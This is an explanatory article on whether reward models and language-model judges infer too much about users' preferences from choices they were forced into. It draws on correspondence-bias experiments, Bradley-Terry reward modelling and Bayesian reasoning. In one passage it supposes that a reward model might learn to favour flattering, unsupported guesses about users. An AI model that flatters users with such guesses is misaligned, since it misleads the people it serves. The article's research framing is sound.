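# Do reward models and language model judges overattribute constrained choices to preference?

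## What would it mean for a learned evaluator to overattribute a choice to preference?

People tend to conclude that someone's actions reflect what that person is like, even when circumstances left the person little choice. Social psychologists call this correspondence bias and have studied it since the 1960s. In the best-known experiments, students read political essays whose writers had been told which side to argue, then judged what the writers really thought.

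Learned evaluators, which are models that score or compare text, could make the same mistake. Companies use them to train and test chatbots and other AI systems, and many of the texts they evaluate concern what people want. An evaluator would overattribute if it treated a forced choice as a sign of preference, because it would infer more about the person's preferences than the evidence supports. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the essay experiment on the models that supply rewards in training, so most of the evidence is indirect.

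Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they took a night-shift job because it was the only offer they had, and asks for help planning their week. The chatbot drafts two replies with the same advice about sleep and meals. Reply A adds that night work clearly suits the user and suggests looking for a permanent night-shift job. Reply B instead asks whether the user would like to move to day shifts at some point. An evaluator then compares the two replies.

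Reply A is the warmer one, and some users would enjoy it. But the message gives almost no support for its guess. The user had two options, the night job and no job, and these made up the choice set. Taking the job is good evidence that they preferred night work to unemployment. It is very poor evidence that they prefer nights to days, because they had no day job to turn down. A person who loves nights and a person who dislikes them would probably both have accepted. That makes the lack of other offers a constraint, meaning a feature of the situation that would lead people with different preferences to act alike. (Someone with a real horror of night work might have stayed unemployed, so the choice does carry a little information.)

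### Preference data, reward models and judges

Many evaluators are trained on preference data, which records the options that people or judges chose. A typical record holds a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which response the annotator preferred. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating these labels as ground truth. Annotators choose under instructions and time pressure, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Reply A is confident about the user's tastes, so it could benefit from this tendency.

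A reward model learns from such records to score responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure. Developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect comparisons between responses, and fit a reward model to those comparisons. They then generate new responses with the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number.

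What connects the comparisons to that number is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If reply A has the score r_A and reply B has the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the formula predicts that annotators will pick reply A about 73 times in 100, because 1/(1 + exp(-1)) is about 0.73. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, and a score of 2 can't be interpreted on its own.

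Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's actual pick. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked reply A and 1.31 if they picked reply B. A pick for B also pushes A's score down relative to B's. If the model had only this pair to fit, and 73% of annotators picked reply A, the scores would settle about 1 apart. That gap would be the same whether those annotators liked the warmth of reply A or shared its guess about night work. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that the score represents whatever aspects of a response the annotator was using.

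A language model judge is a language model prompted to rate or compare texts or behaviour. Developers can use its verdicts in training in two ways. They may use them as labels in preference data; *From Approximation to Emergence* lists AI feedback as a source of labels alongside ordinary annotators, expert raters and automatic checks. Or they may skip the reward model and use the judge's rating as the reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers did this with about 117,000 user instructions. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. If the judge assigned 60% to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, the reward would be 4.4. The researchers chose the average because it separates responses more finely than a single whole-number score. It would also turn a slight lean toward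 reply A into a slightly higher reward.

### Where the inference can happen

A learned evaluator can involve an inference from choice to preference at three points: when a model is asked directly what someone wants, when it scores a reply that presumes what someone wants, and when a reward function is fitted to recorded choices. Evidence about one may reveal little about the others, so it helps to consider them separately.

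A researcher can test for overattribution directly by showing a judge the night-shift message and asking it to rate, from 0 to 100, how much the user likes working nights. A slightly higher rating than the judge gives a similar person whose working hours it does not know is justified, because people who would rather have stayed unemployed would not have taken the job. Overattribution would be a rating clearly above that small allowance. Researchers already use language models for similar tasks. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) tests whether a language model can learn a person's preferences from observed choices and then recommend options that fit them in new problems. The study uses the standard economic framework, in which choices reveal preferences. This is reasonable there because the choices are budget problems that include the spending limits. A CV or purchase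 history, however, usually lists what someone took and omits what they could not get.

Reply scoring is harder to examine because the evaluator only scores replies A and B and is never asked about the user. Overattribution here would mean that reply A is marked down too little for its unsupported guess, or is even rewarded for it. A single pair of scores cannot show whether this has happened, because reply A might score higher just for being friendlier. It is more informative to change the user's message and score the same replies again. If the user had written that they picked nights over a day job at the same pay, reply A's guess would be fair. An evaluator that accounts for the constraint should therefore favour reply A less when the night job was the only offer. If the score difference is 1 under both messages, the constraint has not affected it. That result would still have more than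 one explanation, since a reward model might have learned to favour compliments about users whether or not they are true.

The problem takes a more mathematical form in inverse reinforcement learning, where an algorithm infers a reward function, a formula for how much people value each outcome, from their recorded choices. Lambert describes this method as closely related to reward modelling, although researchers mostly treat the two as separate fields. The algorithm requires information about both what people did and what else they could have done.

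*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when an algorithm that infers preferences from choices is wrong about which options a person had. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger pack next to it. An algorithm that assumes the shopper considered both packs will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The algorithm assumes that a person picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where a larger β means that the person picks the best option more reliably. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again. Given the night-shift worker's true choice set, the algorithm learns that they prefer night work to unemployment. If a programmer wrongly adds a day job to the set,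 the algorithm also learns that the worker turned down day work, even though they never had that option.

Freedman and colleagues used small simulated worlds to measure the effect of misjudging which options a person had considered. In one, a simulated person had to demonstrate a route across a grid containing lava and considered only routes that ended at the goal. The algorithm assumed that the person had also considered, and rejected, a route that avoided the lava but stopped short of the goal, so its estimate of the person's preferences was badly wrong. When the researchers drew the choice sets at random, the median loss from such errors was zero, because the wrong estimate often led to the same behaviour as the right one. In the most extreme case, however, the algorithm's estimate moved strongly toward the opposite of the true reward. These experiments show what can happen when an algorithm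 leaves out a constraint, but not how often reward models or language model judges do so. Ordinary preference data also records at least part of the choice set, because it includes both responses.

### Correspondence bias and the terms people confuse with it

Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, define the bias as drawing conclusions about a person's lasting dispositions from behaviour that the situation can entirely explain. Dispositions include abilities and character traits, but the ones relevant to learned evaluators are attitudes and preferences. The bias violates the psychologist Harold Kelley's 1967 discounting principle that one should not credit an effect to one cause when another plausible cause is also present. Gilbert and Malone compare a person to a balloon, which may or may not contain helium if it rises on a windy day. In the night-shift case, discounting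 means thinking it less likely that the user likes nights after learning that they had no other offer.

Many writers use "fundamental attribution error" as a synonym for correspondence bias. The psychologist Lee Ross introduced the phrase in 1977, and Gilbert and Malone use it to mean underestimating the power of situations, which they count as one of four causes of correspondence bias. An observer might make this error by knowing that the night job was the worker's only offer and still thinking that most people would have held out for something better. The other three causes would apply if the observer never learned that it was the only offer, read a neutral remark about quiet corridors as enthusiasm because of the setting in which the worker made it, or started from "likes nights" and then corrected too little.

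Underestimating a situation can also make an observer infer too little about preference. Suppose someone turns down their only job offer, which is for night work. The refusal suggests a strong dislike of night work, but an observer who thinks the pressure to accept was weak will underestimate that dislike. Ross's error can therefore occur without correspondence bias.

The actor-observer difference is the claim that people explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's behaviour by character. A night-shift worker says she took the job because "it was the only offer", while her neighbour says "she's a night owl". The evidence for this difference in humans is poor, and Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of 170 tests found practically no such asymmetry. Even where the difference exists, it is a poor measure of correspondence bias, because an evaluator that attributed every choice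 to character, whoever made it, would overattribute constantly and still show no actor-observer difference.

AI researchers have mixed these ideas. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 language models for 30 biases. They quote Ross's definition of the fundamental attribution error and mention the essay experiments, but they score the bias by the difference between an actor's explanation and an observer's. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reuses their tests and describes the error as attributing other people's actions to traits rather than context. A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model gives too little weight to a constraint.

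Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, use the term "actor-observer asymmetry" correctly for what they measure. They gave language models records of ambiguous failures and asked for the cause twice, once in the role of the agent that failed and once in the role of an outside reviewer. They call the asymmetry well established in social psychology and cite Malle for it, although Malle's findings cast doubt on that claim. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, use the term in another sense. They compare how models explain the successes and failures of people of different genders, races, religions and nationalities, and their "Actor-Observer" setting adds an onlooker to the prompt who explains someone else's result.

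Other studies use attribution theory for different purposes. Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit (2026), in *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics*, define "social-attribution bias" as uneven reliance on personal and situational causes. When they asked three models which kind of cause matters more for inferring the intent behind a social media post, all three gave too little weight to the writer's own goals, which is close to the opposite of overattribution. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, address constraint more directly, since they label whether each person in a story acted freely or under coercion, authority or pressure. But they ask models how much responsibility and blame the person deserves, which is different from asking what the person preferred, because a judge could excuse a soldier who fired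 under orders and still rate him as eager to fire.

### The free condition, the assigned condition and the attitude gap

The design of the essay experiments avoids most of this confusion. The researcher tells observers either that the writer chose which side to argue (the free condition) or that someone else chose it (the assigned condition). Half the essays in each condition argue for a position and half argue against it, and observers estimate each writer's true attitude. The attitude gap is the average attitude observers infer for writers who argued in favour, minus the average for those who argued against.

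To fit this design, the night-shift example needs a second worker who took a day job. In the free condition, both workers were offered both jobs. In the assigned condition, each was offered only the job they took. Nobody assigned them that job, but the lack of another offer has the same effect here. Suppose, hypothetically, that a judge rates liking for night work at 80 for the free night worker and 25 for the free day worker, a gap of 55. If it rates the assigned workers at 60 and 40, the gap is 20. The judge has discounted the forced choice considerably but still treated it as evidence of preference. Without the free condition, a judge that always answered 50 would pass, because its assigned gap would be zero even though it infers nothing from any choice.

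Whether a gap of 20 is too large depends on how likely someone with a different preference would have been to make the same choice under the constraint. Gilbert and Malone distinguish constraints that remove options from those that change the consequences of choosing them. A missing job offer removes an option. A debate coach's order makes refusal embarrassing but still possible, so the resulting essay may carry some information about its author.

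## What did the essay experiments with people find?

*The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967) tested a theory that the psychologists Edward Jones and Keith Davis had published two years earlier. According to the theory, people learn most about someone from an unexpected opinion that the person offered freely, and little from an opinion that nearly everyone holds or that the person had to express. The experiments partly supported the theory. However, readers who knew that someone else had picked the writer's side still thought the writer leaned toward that side, which the theory did not predict.

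### The Castro essays

In the first experiment, 51 psychology students at Duke University read an exam answer about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly by a student at another university. The answer was about 200 words long, with spelling mistakes and crossings-out, and was of roughly C+ quality. The exam question appeared above it. In the free condition, the writer could either defend or criticise Castro's Cuba. In the assigned condition, the question specified which side the writer had to take, and the answer always took that side.

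The students then estimated how much the writer would really agree with ten statements, such as that Cuba had as much right as any other country to choose its own form of government. Each answer was scored from 1 to 7, so the total could range from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). The pro-Castro statements were milder than the anti-Castro ones, so the midpoint of 40 was not neutral. The students' own views averaged 32.23.

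| Average attitude inferred | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Attitude gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free condition | 59.62 | 17.38 | 42.24 |
| Assigned condition | 44.10 | 22.87 | 21.23 |

The assignment halved the attitude gap. The students did discount, since they gave less extreme ratings to both assigned writers. But the two averages in the bottom row were still 21 points apart, and they would have been about the same if the students had treated the exam question as a full explanation of the essay. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 1,000 tries.

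Students disagreed widely about the assigned pro-Castro writer, which the averages don't show. Their ratings of that writer had a variance of about 148, while no other group's variance was above 18. Some students seem to have taken the essay almost at face value and others to have ignored it. *On Cognitive Busyness* (Gilbert, Pelham and Krull, 1988) cites this spread as a sign that many readers did not show the bias at all. Only ten students rated that writer, so the split is suggestive at best, but it is a reason not to assume that the typical reader got the answer half right.

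### Ruling out simpler explanations

Some students may have missed or disbelieved the wording of the exam question, so Jones and Harris ran a second experiment. This time the essay was a draft opening statement for a college debate, and the experimenter said aloud whether the team's adviser had chosen the side. Students who read an assigned pro-Castro essay understood that the writer had little choice, rating the writer's freedom at 2.08 on average, on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Yet the attitude gap in the assigned condition was 17.59, again about half the gap of 34.78 in the free condition.

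This time the whole reduction came from the pro-Castro essays. Readers rated the anti-Castro writer at 22.89 when he had chosen his side and 23.74 when he had not. The theory had predicted this, because most American students opposed Castro and it was no surprise that the writer did too, whether or not he had chosen his side. A researcher who had used only anti-Castro essays would have concluded that the assignment made no difference.

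Another possible explanation was that readers did not appreciate what it is like to argue an assigned side. Some of the students in the second experiment therefore had to write an assigned speech about Castro before they read anyone else's. This did not reduce the gap between assigned writers, which was 17.86 among students who had just written an assigned pro-Castro speech and 16.79 among students who had written nothing. In 1974, Melvin Snyder and Edward Jones had participants write essays on an assigned side and then judge other people's assigned essays, and they found the bias again.

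A third explanation is that the readers' inference was partly reasonable, because someone who can produce a decent case for Castro may have thought about the subject and found some of the arguments convincing. To weaken this inference, Jones and Harris supplied the arguments in their third experiment. In it, 121 men heard a recording of a student who received a list of arguments for and against racial segregation, supposedly taken from letters to a newspaper, and then gave a speech on one side. The student was played by an actor with a script, who came across as either a northerner or a southerner. On a scale from 15 to 105, the gap in attributed attitude between the two sides fell from 52.41 in the free condition to 29.77 in the assigned condition for the northerner, and from 51.92 to 25.28 for the southerner.

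Jones and Harris acknowledge that the speaker could still select from the list and arrange what he selected. They expected the gap to disappear if a speaker merely read out a text that someone had handed him. Whether the remaining gap is an error depends on how much a careful reader can infer from what the speaker selected and how he arranged it. These data can't settle that, because it is a question about the right standard.

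A less famous result from the second experiment is harder to excuse. Some readers saw an essay that gave both sides, although the adviser had ordered the writer to take one. A debater who is told to defend Castro and manages only a balanced essay probably dislikes him. Yet readers rated this debater's attitude at 33.00, close to the students' own average, and rated the debater who had followed an order to attack Castro as more hostile to him, at 23.74. Only seven students rated the disobedient debater, so the exact figure means little.

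Jones (1979), in *The rocky road from acts to dispositions*, looked back on a decade of this work. He accepted that critics could blame the early results on flaws in the procedure, but judged that the effect had proved robust and easy to replicate. He noted that the bias can weaken or disappear when the constraint is extreme or when experimenters specifically instruct people to consider the situation.

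A Carleton College teaching page describes a later study by Miller, Jones and Hinkle in which half the participants heard that the experiment was about how good people are at forming accurate first impressions. The other half heard that it was about how situations affect behaviour, and that they would help show how constraining instructions hide what a person is really like. The original Castro instructions resembled the first version, as does a typical prompt for a language model judge, which is a question about what the author thinks, with no mention of situations.

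The task also puts pressure on people to answer. In *The Perceived Value of Constrained Behavior* (1984), participants judged an assigned essay to be "not useful" as evidence, then still inferred the writer's attitude from it. In a second experiment, participants saw other people's guesses about a writer who had no choice of side. They formed a better impression of someone who had made a fairly extreme guess than of someone who had discounted the essay. Part of the attitude gap may therefore come from people doing what they think a good participant does. A language model judge that must return a number from 0 to 100 also has no obvious way to decline.

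### What the replications add

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 published findings, including the essay experiment, with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. About half of them took part in each study. The essay experiment clearly replicated, but only 15 of the 28 findings produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction, and the median effect size fell from 0.60 to 0.15.

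The replication used essays for and against the death penalty. Participants read one essay, then learned that the writer had been assigned the position, and estimated the writer's actual attitude from 1 (against) to 15 (in favour). Across 7,197 people, the average estimate was 10.98 for writers assigned to support the death penalty and 4.45 for writers assigned to oppose it. The gap of 6.53 points is 1.82 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary within a group. Participants also expected the writers to express similar views if they could talk freely, with averages of 10.17 and 4.96. This makes it less likely that participants were rating the essay instead of the writer.

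The gap was larger among people who found the essay persuasive. Readers may take a good argument as a sign of sincerity, or they may find an essay more convincing once they have decided that the writer is sincere. Either way, researchers who test learned evaluators on essays written by language models may get a larger gap than C+ exam answers would produce, because language models write fluent, well-organised essays on any side.

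Klein and colleagues established, with far more people than anyone before them, that readers infer attitudes from assigned essays. Because every essay in this replication was assigned, they did not measure how much readers discount for the assignment. The observed gap of 6.5 would mean that the assignment cut readers' inference in half if the same participants would have shown a gap of 13 for freely chosen essays, but that it had no effect if they would have shown the same gap of 6.5.

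A smaller study in the Philippines shows why the difference matters. *Correspondence Bias in the Attribution of Political Attitudes* (Nalipay, 2017) repeated the first Castro experiment with 145 college students and essays about a controversial reproductive health law, and included both free-choice and assigned conditions. On the same 10-to-70 scale, students who believed the writer had chosen a side freely inferred an average attitude of 53.97 from the essay for the law and 33.31 from the essay against it. When students knew the side was assigned, the averages were 52.75 and 31.50. Knowing about the assignment made no detectable difference to the attitudes they inferred.

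| Study | Free gap | Assigned gap | Share of the gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Harris, first Castro experiment | 42.2 | 21.2 | 50% |
| Jones and Harris, second Castro experiment | 34.8 | 17.6 | 51% |
| Jones and Harris, segregation, northern speaker | 52.4 | 29.8 | 57% |
| Jones and Harris, segregation, southern speaker | 51.9 | 25.3 | 49% |
| Nalipay, reproductive health law | 20.7 | 21.3 | 103% |

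The assigned gap was about 21 points in both the first Castro experiment and the Philippine study, but the free gaps suggest that the American students discounted by half and the Filipino students did not discount. Comparing only the assigned gaps would make the two groups look equally biased.

One study of this size can't support a firm conclusion. With about 36 students in each group, its results are still compatible with a reduction of around 6 points, just over a quarter of the gap in the free condition. The free condition may also have been weaker than Jones and Harris's. Their exam question explicitly let the writer defend or criticise Cuba, whereas Nalipay's asked for a short essay "regarding" the law, so some students may not have thought about the writer's choice of side.

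### Why people correct too little

Jones and Harris borrowed the psychologist Fritz Heider's phrase that behaviour tends to "engulf" the field around it, but admitted that this describes the result without explaining it. Gilbert and Malone object that the essay is the thing to be explained, and that a striking effect does not favour one cause over another. A doctor cannot tell from the severity of vomiting whether a virus or a bacterium caused it. In a language model's prompt, the essay might fill 200 words and the assignment a single sentence. That difference in length could make the assignment easier to overlook, but the error would then be a failure to notice the constraint.

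Gilbert and Malone attribute the error to the four causes described earlier, which range from missing the constraint to correcting a first impression too little. A learned evaluator could make the same error without sharing any of these causes, because it learned from text and ratings by people who under-correct. The implications of each cause for language models are therefore predictions based on how the models work, and the human experiments do not confirm them.

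### Missing the constraint

Ignorance of the constraint cannot explain the essay results, because the researchers told participants about the assignment and checked that they had understood it. Gilbert and Malone illustrate such ignorance with a quiz game that Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz ran in 1977. They arbitrarily made some participants quizmasters and others contestants. The quizmasters wrote questions from their own obscure knowledge, and the contestants missed many of them. Observers concluded that the quizmasters were brighter than the contestants.

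Gilbert and Malone say the observers could not see how badly the roles handicapped the contestants. The example is not a perfect fit, because anyone watching could tell who was asking the questions and may only have misjudged how much of an advantage that was. Walker, Christenfeld and Vul argue in *Successes of the Intuitive Psychologist* that the observers' judgements were reasonable. The game also concerns knowledge, so it provides no direct evidence about preference.

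A language model should overattribute choices to preference when the text leaves out the constraint, and stop when the text includes it. The analogy with people holds well here because a model has only its prompt and its training to go on. If a judge still overattributes the choice in the night-shift message, something else is responsible, because the user says outright that there was no other offer.

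A debate coach's order affects the essay only through the writer's understanding of it, so the situation as the writer saw it is what matters. But people find it hard to set aside knowledge that another person lacks. In a 1994 study by Boaz Keysar, participants knew that Linda had disliked a restaurant that Ely recommended. When she left him a note calling it marvellous, they thought Ely would detect the sarcasm, although he didn't know she had disliked it.

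A judge would make a parallel mistake if it learned of a day job that the night-shift worker never heard about and counted it as rejected, like the peanuts that the shopper never noticed. This could happen, but probably for a different reason than in people. Gilbert and Malone trace people's error partly to a belief that their own perceptions simply record the world. A language model could make the mistake without that belief, by using a fact in its prompt without working out who knew it.

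### Misjudging how strong the constraint is

Observers can know that someone was ordered to do something and still underestimate how likely people are to comply. Nearly all students agree to write essays against their own views when researchers ask them to. But when Steven Sherman asked students in 1980 to predict whether they would agree, nearly three quarters said they would refuse. A reader who also expects students to refuse will think that a student who wrote the essay must have had some sympathy with its position.

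People make this mistake partly because they judge how common a behaviour is by how easily they can imagine it, and their own choice comes to mind first. Ross and two other colleagues asked students whether they would walk around wearing a sign that read "Eat at Joe's". Both those who agreed and those who refused thought their own choice was typical.

Gilbert and Malone don't treat this as a general law. Social psychologists choose situations whose power will surprise people, so their experiments can't show how often people underestimate situations in ordinary life. People sometimes make the opposite mistake. In one experiment, participants gave a supervisor's monitoring too much credit for an employee's honest work, and so underestimated the employee's honesty.

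A language model has no history of accepting or refusing requests from experimenters, so the human mechanism applies poorly to it. It could still learn the error from its training text, which includes many confident statements about what people would never do, but also textbook accounts of famous obedience experiments that suggest the opposite. This suggests that models will judge well-known constraints better than obscure ones. A researcher can easily check this separately from any judgement about attitudes by asking the model what share of Castro's opponents would write the essay if their adviser told them to, and comparing the answer with how people actually behave.

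### Misreading the behaviour

Knowing about a constraint can make the bias worse. In 1976 Melvin Snyder and Arthur Frankel showed participants a silent film of a young woman in an interview. They told some participants that the topic was politics and others that it was sex. Among participants who learned the topic after the film, those told it was sex rated the woman as a less anxious person than those told it was politics. This fits the discounting principle, because they allowed for the fact that questions about sex would make most people nervous.

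Participants who learned the topic before the film came to the opposite conclusion. They expected a woman discussing sex to be nervous, and this apparently led them to see more nervousness in her ambiguous movements. They then made an allowance for the topic, but they subtracted it from an exaggerated impression of her nervousness. For example, if the topic produces 5 units of nervousness and the viewer sees 8, subtracting 5 leaves 3 units to attribute to the woman's character.

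An assigned essay could work in the same way. A reader who knows that the writer had to defend Castro expects a pro-Castro essay, and may read a lukewarm one as more enthusiastic than it is. Order could also matter for language models, but for a different reason. In most of them, the internal representation of each word depends only on that word and the text before it. If the prompt mentions the assignment before the essay, the assignment can affect how the model represents every sentence of the essay, but if the prompt mentions it afterwards, the model can only combine it with an essay it has already processed.

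The analogy is a reason to test both orders, but a weak basis for predicting which would produce the larger gap. Expectations sometimes push perceptions away from them. Gilbert and Malone give the example of a Baptist who expects a sermon on Christian morals, hears a talk on the health benefits of bisexuality, and finds it more liberal than it was. A plainly argued essay also leaves less room for interpretation than a silent film.

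### Starting from the person and correcting too little

The remaining cause has the most direct experimental support in the essay setting. As Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) recount, Jones suggested that observers start from the behaviour and then adjust too little for the situation. Gilbert and colleagues developed this into an account in which the observer recognises what someone is doing ("he is arguing against abortion"), infers a matching trait or attitude ("he opposes abortion"), and only then corrects for the circumstances ("but they told him to"). The inference takes little effort but the correction takes much more, so distraction should impair the correction and leave the inference intact.

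To test this, they played students a recorded speech for or against legal abortion. Every student knew that the experimenter had picked the speaker's side at random and had given him two newspaper editorials to draw on. Some students only listened. The others expected to write and give an assigned speech of their own afterwards, which was meant to occupy part of their attention. On a 13-point scale, the attitude gap was 3.3 for the students who only listened and 6.4 for those who expected to give a speech.

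The busy students remembered the speaker's assigned side just as well as the others did. They also had reason to sympathise with him, since they would soon be in his position. However, the researchers removed 16 of the 63 students for suspecting a deception, and the study had no condition in which the speaker chose his side freely, which would have shown whether the busy students were still discounting at all. Waiting to give a speech might also change how people listen in ways other than distracting them.

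Their other experiment dealt with this last worry by distracting some students with the constraint itself. Students watched seven silent clips of a woman in conversation, and in five of them she looked anxious. Subtitles gave the topic of each clip. Half the students saw embarrassing topics, such as sexual fantasies and public humiliation, on the anxious clips. The other half saw only mild topics, such as world travel. Some students in each group also had to memorise the topics. Students who had nothing to memorise rated the woman's general anxiety 2.52 points lower when the topics were embarrassing. Among those who memorised the topics, the difference was only 0.40 points.

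The memorisers recalled the topics better than the other students, scoring 11.79 out of 14 against 10.30, but hardly used them. Among the memorisers, those who remembered the most used the information least, though this comparison involved groups of only 11 and 13 people. Gilbert and colleagues favour limited mental resources as the explanation, but acknowledge that other explanations would fit the data.

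They also guessed that people without a second task make only a slight error, because everyone is a little distracted. They described correspondence bias as "inevitably very small". The 6.53-point gap that Klein and colleagues later found is hard to reconcile with this, unless much of it was justified.

Gilbert and Malone describe work by Douglas Krull, who found that observers who want to learn about a situation start with the situation rather than the person ("that must be an embarrassing topic"), then correct for the person. When distracted, they attribute too much of the behavior to the situation. Part of the bias in the essay experiments may therefore come from the question researchers ask.

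The parallel with language models is weakest here. These experiments give no evidence that a model first infers an attitude and then corrects it, and a model with the assignment in its prompt doesn't have to work to remember it. A standard reward model returns a score without writing out any reasoning, but its single pass through a large network involves many stages of computation, some of which might take the constraint into account. It is therefore not clearly comparable to a person who has to answer at once. If a judge's attitude gap grew when it had a second task, or shrank when it reasoned before answering, that would match the human pattern, but the cause could still be different.

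The memory result is useful even if the explanation for it doesn't apply to language model judges. A judge might correctly report that the night job was the user's only offer, but still rate the user's liking for night work as if the user had turned down a day job. Asking the judge to repeat the constraint would not reveal this error.

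## How much should a constraint reduce the inference?

Calling an inference too strong implies that a weaker one would have been right. Jones and Harris reasoned that an assigned essay should reveal almost nothing about its writer's attitude, so any sizeable gap between the attitudes attributed to assigned writers looked like an error. Probability theory gives a less strict standard: how much a constraint should weaken the inference depends on how many people without the attitude would have acted the same way.

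### The likelihood ratio

Take a student whose exam question told him to defend Castro. Let c be the probability that the situation dictated the act, meaning that he would have written the essay whatever he thought. Otherwise he writes what he likes. Let q1 be the probability that a supporter of Castro would freely write a favourable essay, and q0 the probability that an opponent would. A supporter then writes the essay with probability c + (1 - c)q1, and an opponent with probability c + (1 - c)q0. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

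LR = [c + (1 - c)q1] / [c + (1 - c)q0]

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability from evidence, multiplies the reader's prior odds by this ratio. Suppose q1 is 0.9, q0 is 0.1, and the reader starts with even odds that the student supports Castro. If c is 0, the ratio is 9, the odds become 9 to 1, and the probability of support is 0.90. If c is 0.5, the ratio is 0.95/0.55, or about 1.73, and the probability is 0.63. If c is 0.9, the ratio is 0.99/0.91 and the probability is 0.52, barely above the initial 0.50.

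| c | Opponents who would write the essay | Likelihood ratio | Probability of support | Share of the free gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9.00 | 0.90 | 100% |
| 0.33 | 40% | 2.33 | 0.70 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 1.73 | 0.63 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 1.09 | 0.52 | 5% |
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0% |

The last column compares favourable and critical essays. When c is 0.5, the reader puts the probability of support at 0.63 after an assigned favourable essay and 0.37 after an assigned critical one. That gap of 0.27 is a third of the 0.80 gap for free essays.

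American students in the Castro experiments kept about half of the free gap. In this simple version, keeping half is right only if c is about a third, which means 60% of Castro's opponents would not have written the essay. The comparison is rough because the experiments measured average attitudes on a scale, while the formula gives the probability that someone is a supporter.

The prior odds matter too. If only one student in ten supports Castro, a free essay raises the probability of support to 0.50, while an assigned one with c at 0.9 raises it to only 0.11. When a position is popular, the prior can account for nearly all of the estimate. In *Inferences about Actions Performed in Constraining Contexts* (Forsyth, 2004), 221 students estimated how many of their peers favoured seatbelts before reading an essay on the subject. Those who then read an assigned essay in favour had estimated 60%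 on average, and they put the chance that its writer favoured seatbelts at 66.5%, which was not a statistically significant increase. A judge that attributes a popular view to an assigned writer may likewise be repeating the base rate.

### Why the discount is rarely total

According to Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, an assigned essay is no evidence of its writer's attitude if the side was assigned without regard to that attitude and the pressure was equally compelling for writers of every attitude. Both conditions often fail.

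A constraint should reduce the inference less when some people would refuse to comply. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, report that only about 67% of students complied when Steven Sherman asked them to write in support of a controversial school policy. If opponents refuse more often than supporters, a finished essay shows at least that the writer did not mind the position enough to refuse. An essay written at gunpoint in a Cuban prison would not show even that. In the paper's model, a reader should discount the essay almost completely only when more than 98% of people would comply.

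People also choose their situations, and others choose situations for them. A debate coach might give the pro-Castro side to the student who seems most sympathetic, and in many experiments readers learn only that someone assigned the side, not how. In the night-shift example, a worker may have had only one offer because they applied only for night jobs. The lack of a day offer would then be evidence that they prefer nights. It would not be evidence of that if they had applied everywhere and heard back from one employer.

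The essay can also show things that the assignment doesn't explain, such as how hard the writer tried. Jennings places attitudes and essays on a scale from -4 to 4 and assumes that a writer aims for a compromise between their own attitude, a, and the requested position, p. The average essay falls at a(1 - s) + ps, where s is the strength of the request, from 0 to 1. Suppose a teacher asks for an essay at 2, with a strength of 0.75, and the student hands in one at 1. A neutral student would have written one at 1.5, so this student probably leans the other way, and the model estimates an attitude of -0.72. If the strength had been only 0.25, a neutral student would have written an essay at 0.5, and the model would estimate mild support, at 0.56, from the same essay.

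When a writer's side is assigned, people sometimes infer more from how strongly the writer argues than from the side itself. In a 1971 experiment by Jones and three colleagues, readers saw strong or weak essays for or against legalising marijuana. When they believed the writer had chosen the side freely, they still took a weak essay in favour as a sign of support. When they believed the side had been assigned, they thought the writer of a weak essay in favour was more opposed to legalisation than the writer of a weak essay against it. Walker and colleagues compare this to a lukewarm letter of recommendation, where the faint praise is more informative than the fact that someone wrote the letter.

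So an evaluator should still consider what a constrained person says. The night-shift worker accepting the job is weak evidence about their tastes, but if they then described the empty streets at 4 a.m. with delight, that would be good evidence, because the lack of other offers would do little to explain their delight.

### How much of the human effect is reasonable?

The right discount is rarely total, so some of the attitude gap in the essay experiments must be justified. The psychologists Michael Morris and Richard Larrick argued this in 1995. They showed that an act adds no evidence for a matching attitude when the situation alone would always produce it, but that a careful reasoner should still infer something when the situation would only sometimes produce it. They also repeated the Castro experiment and asked readers for the relevant probabilities, such as how likely an opponent of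 Castro would be to write the essay if instructed to. On average, the readers assumed that 85% of people would comply. According to Walker and colleagues, the attitudes the readers inferred were consistent with the probabilities they gave.

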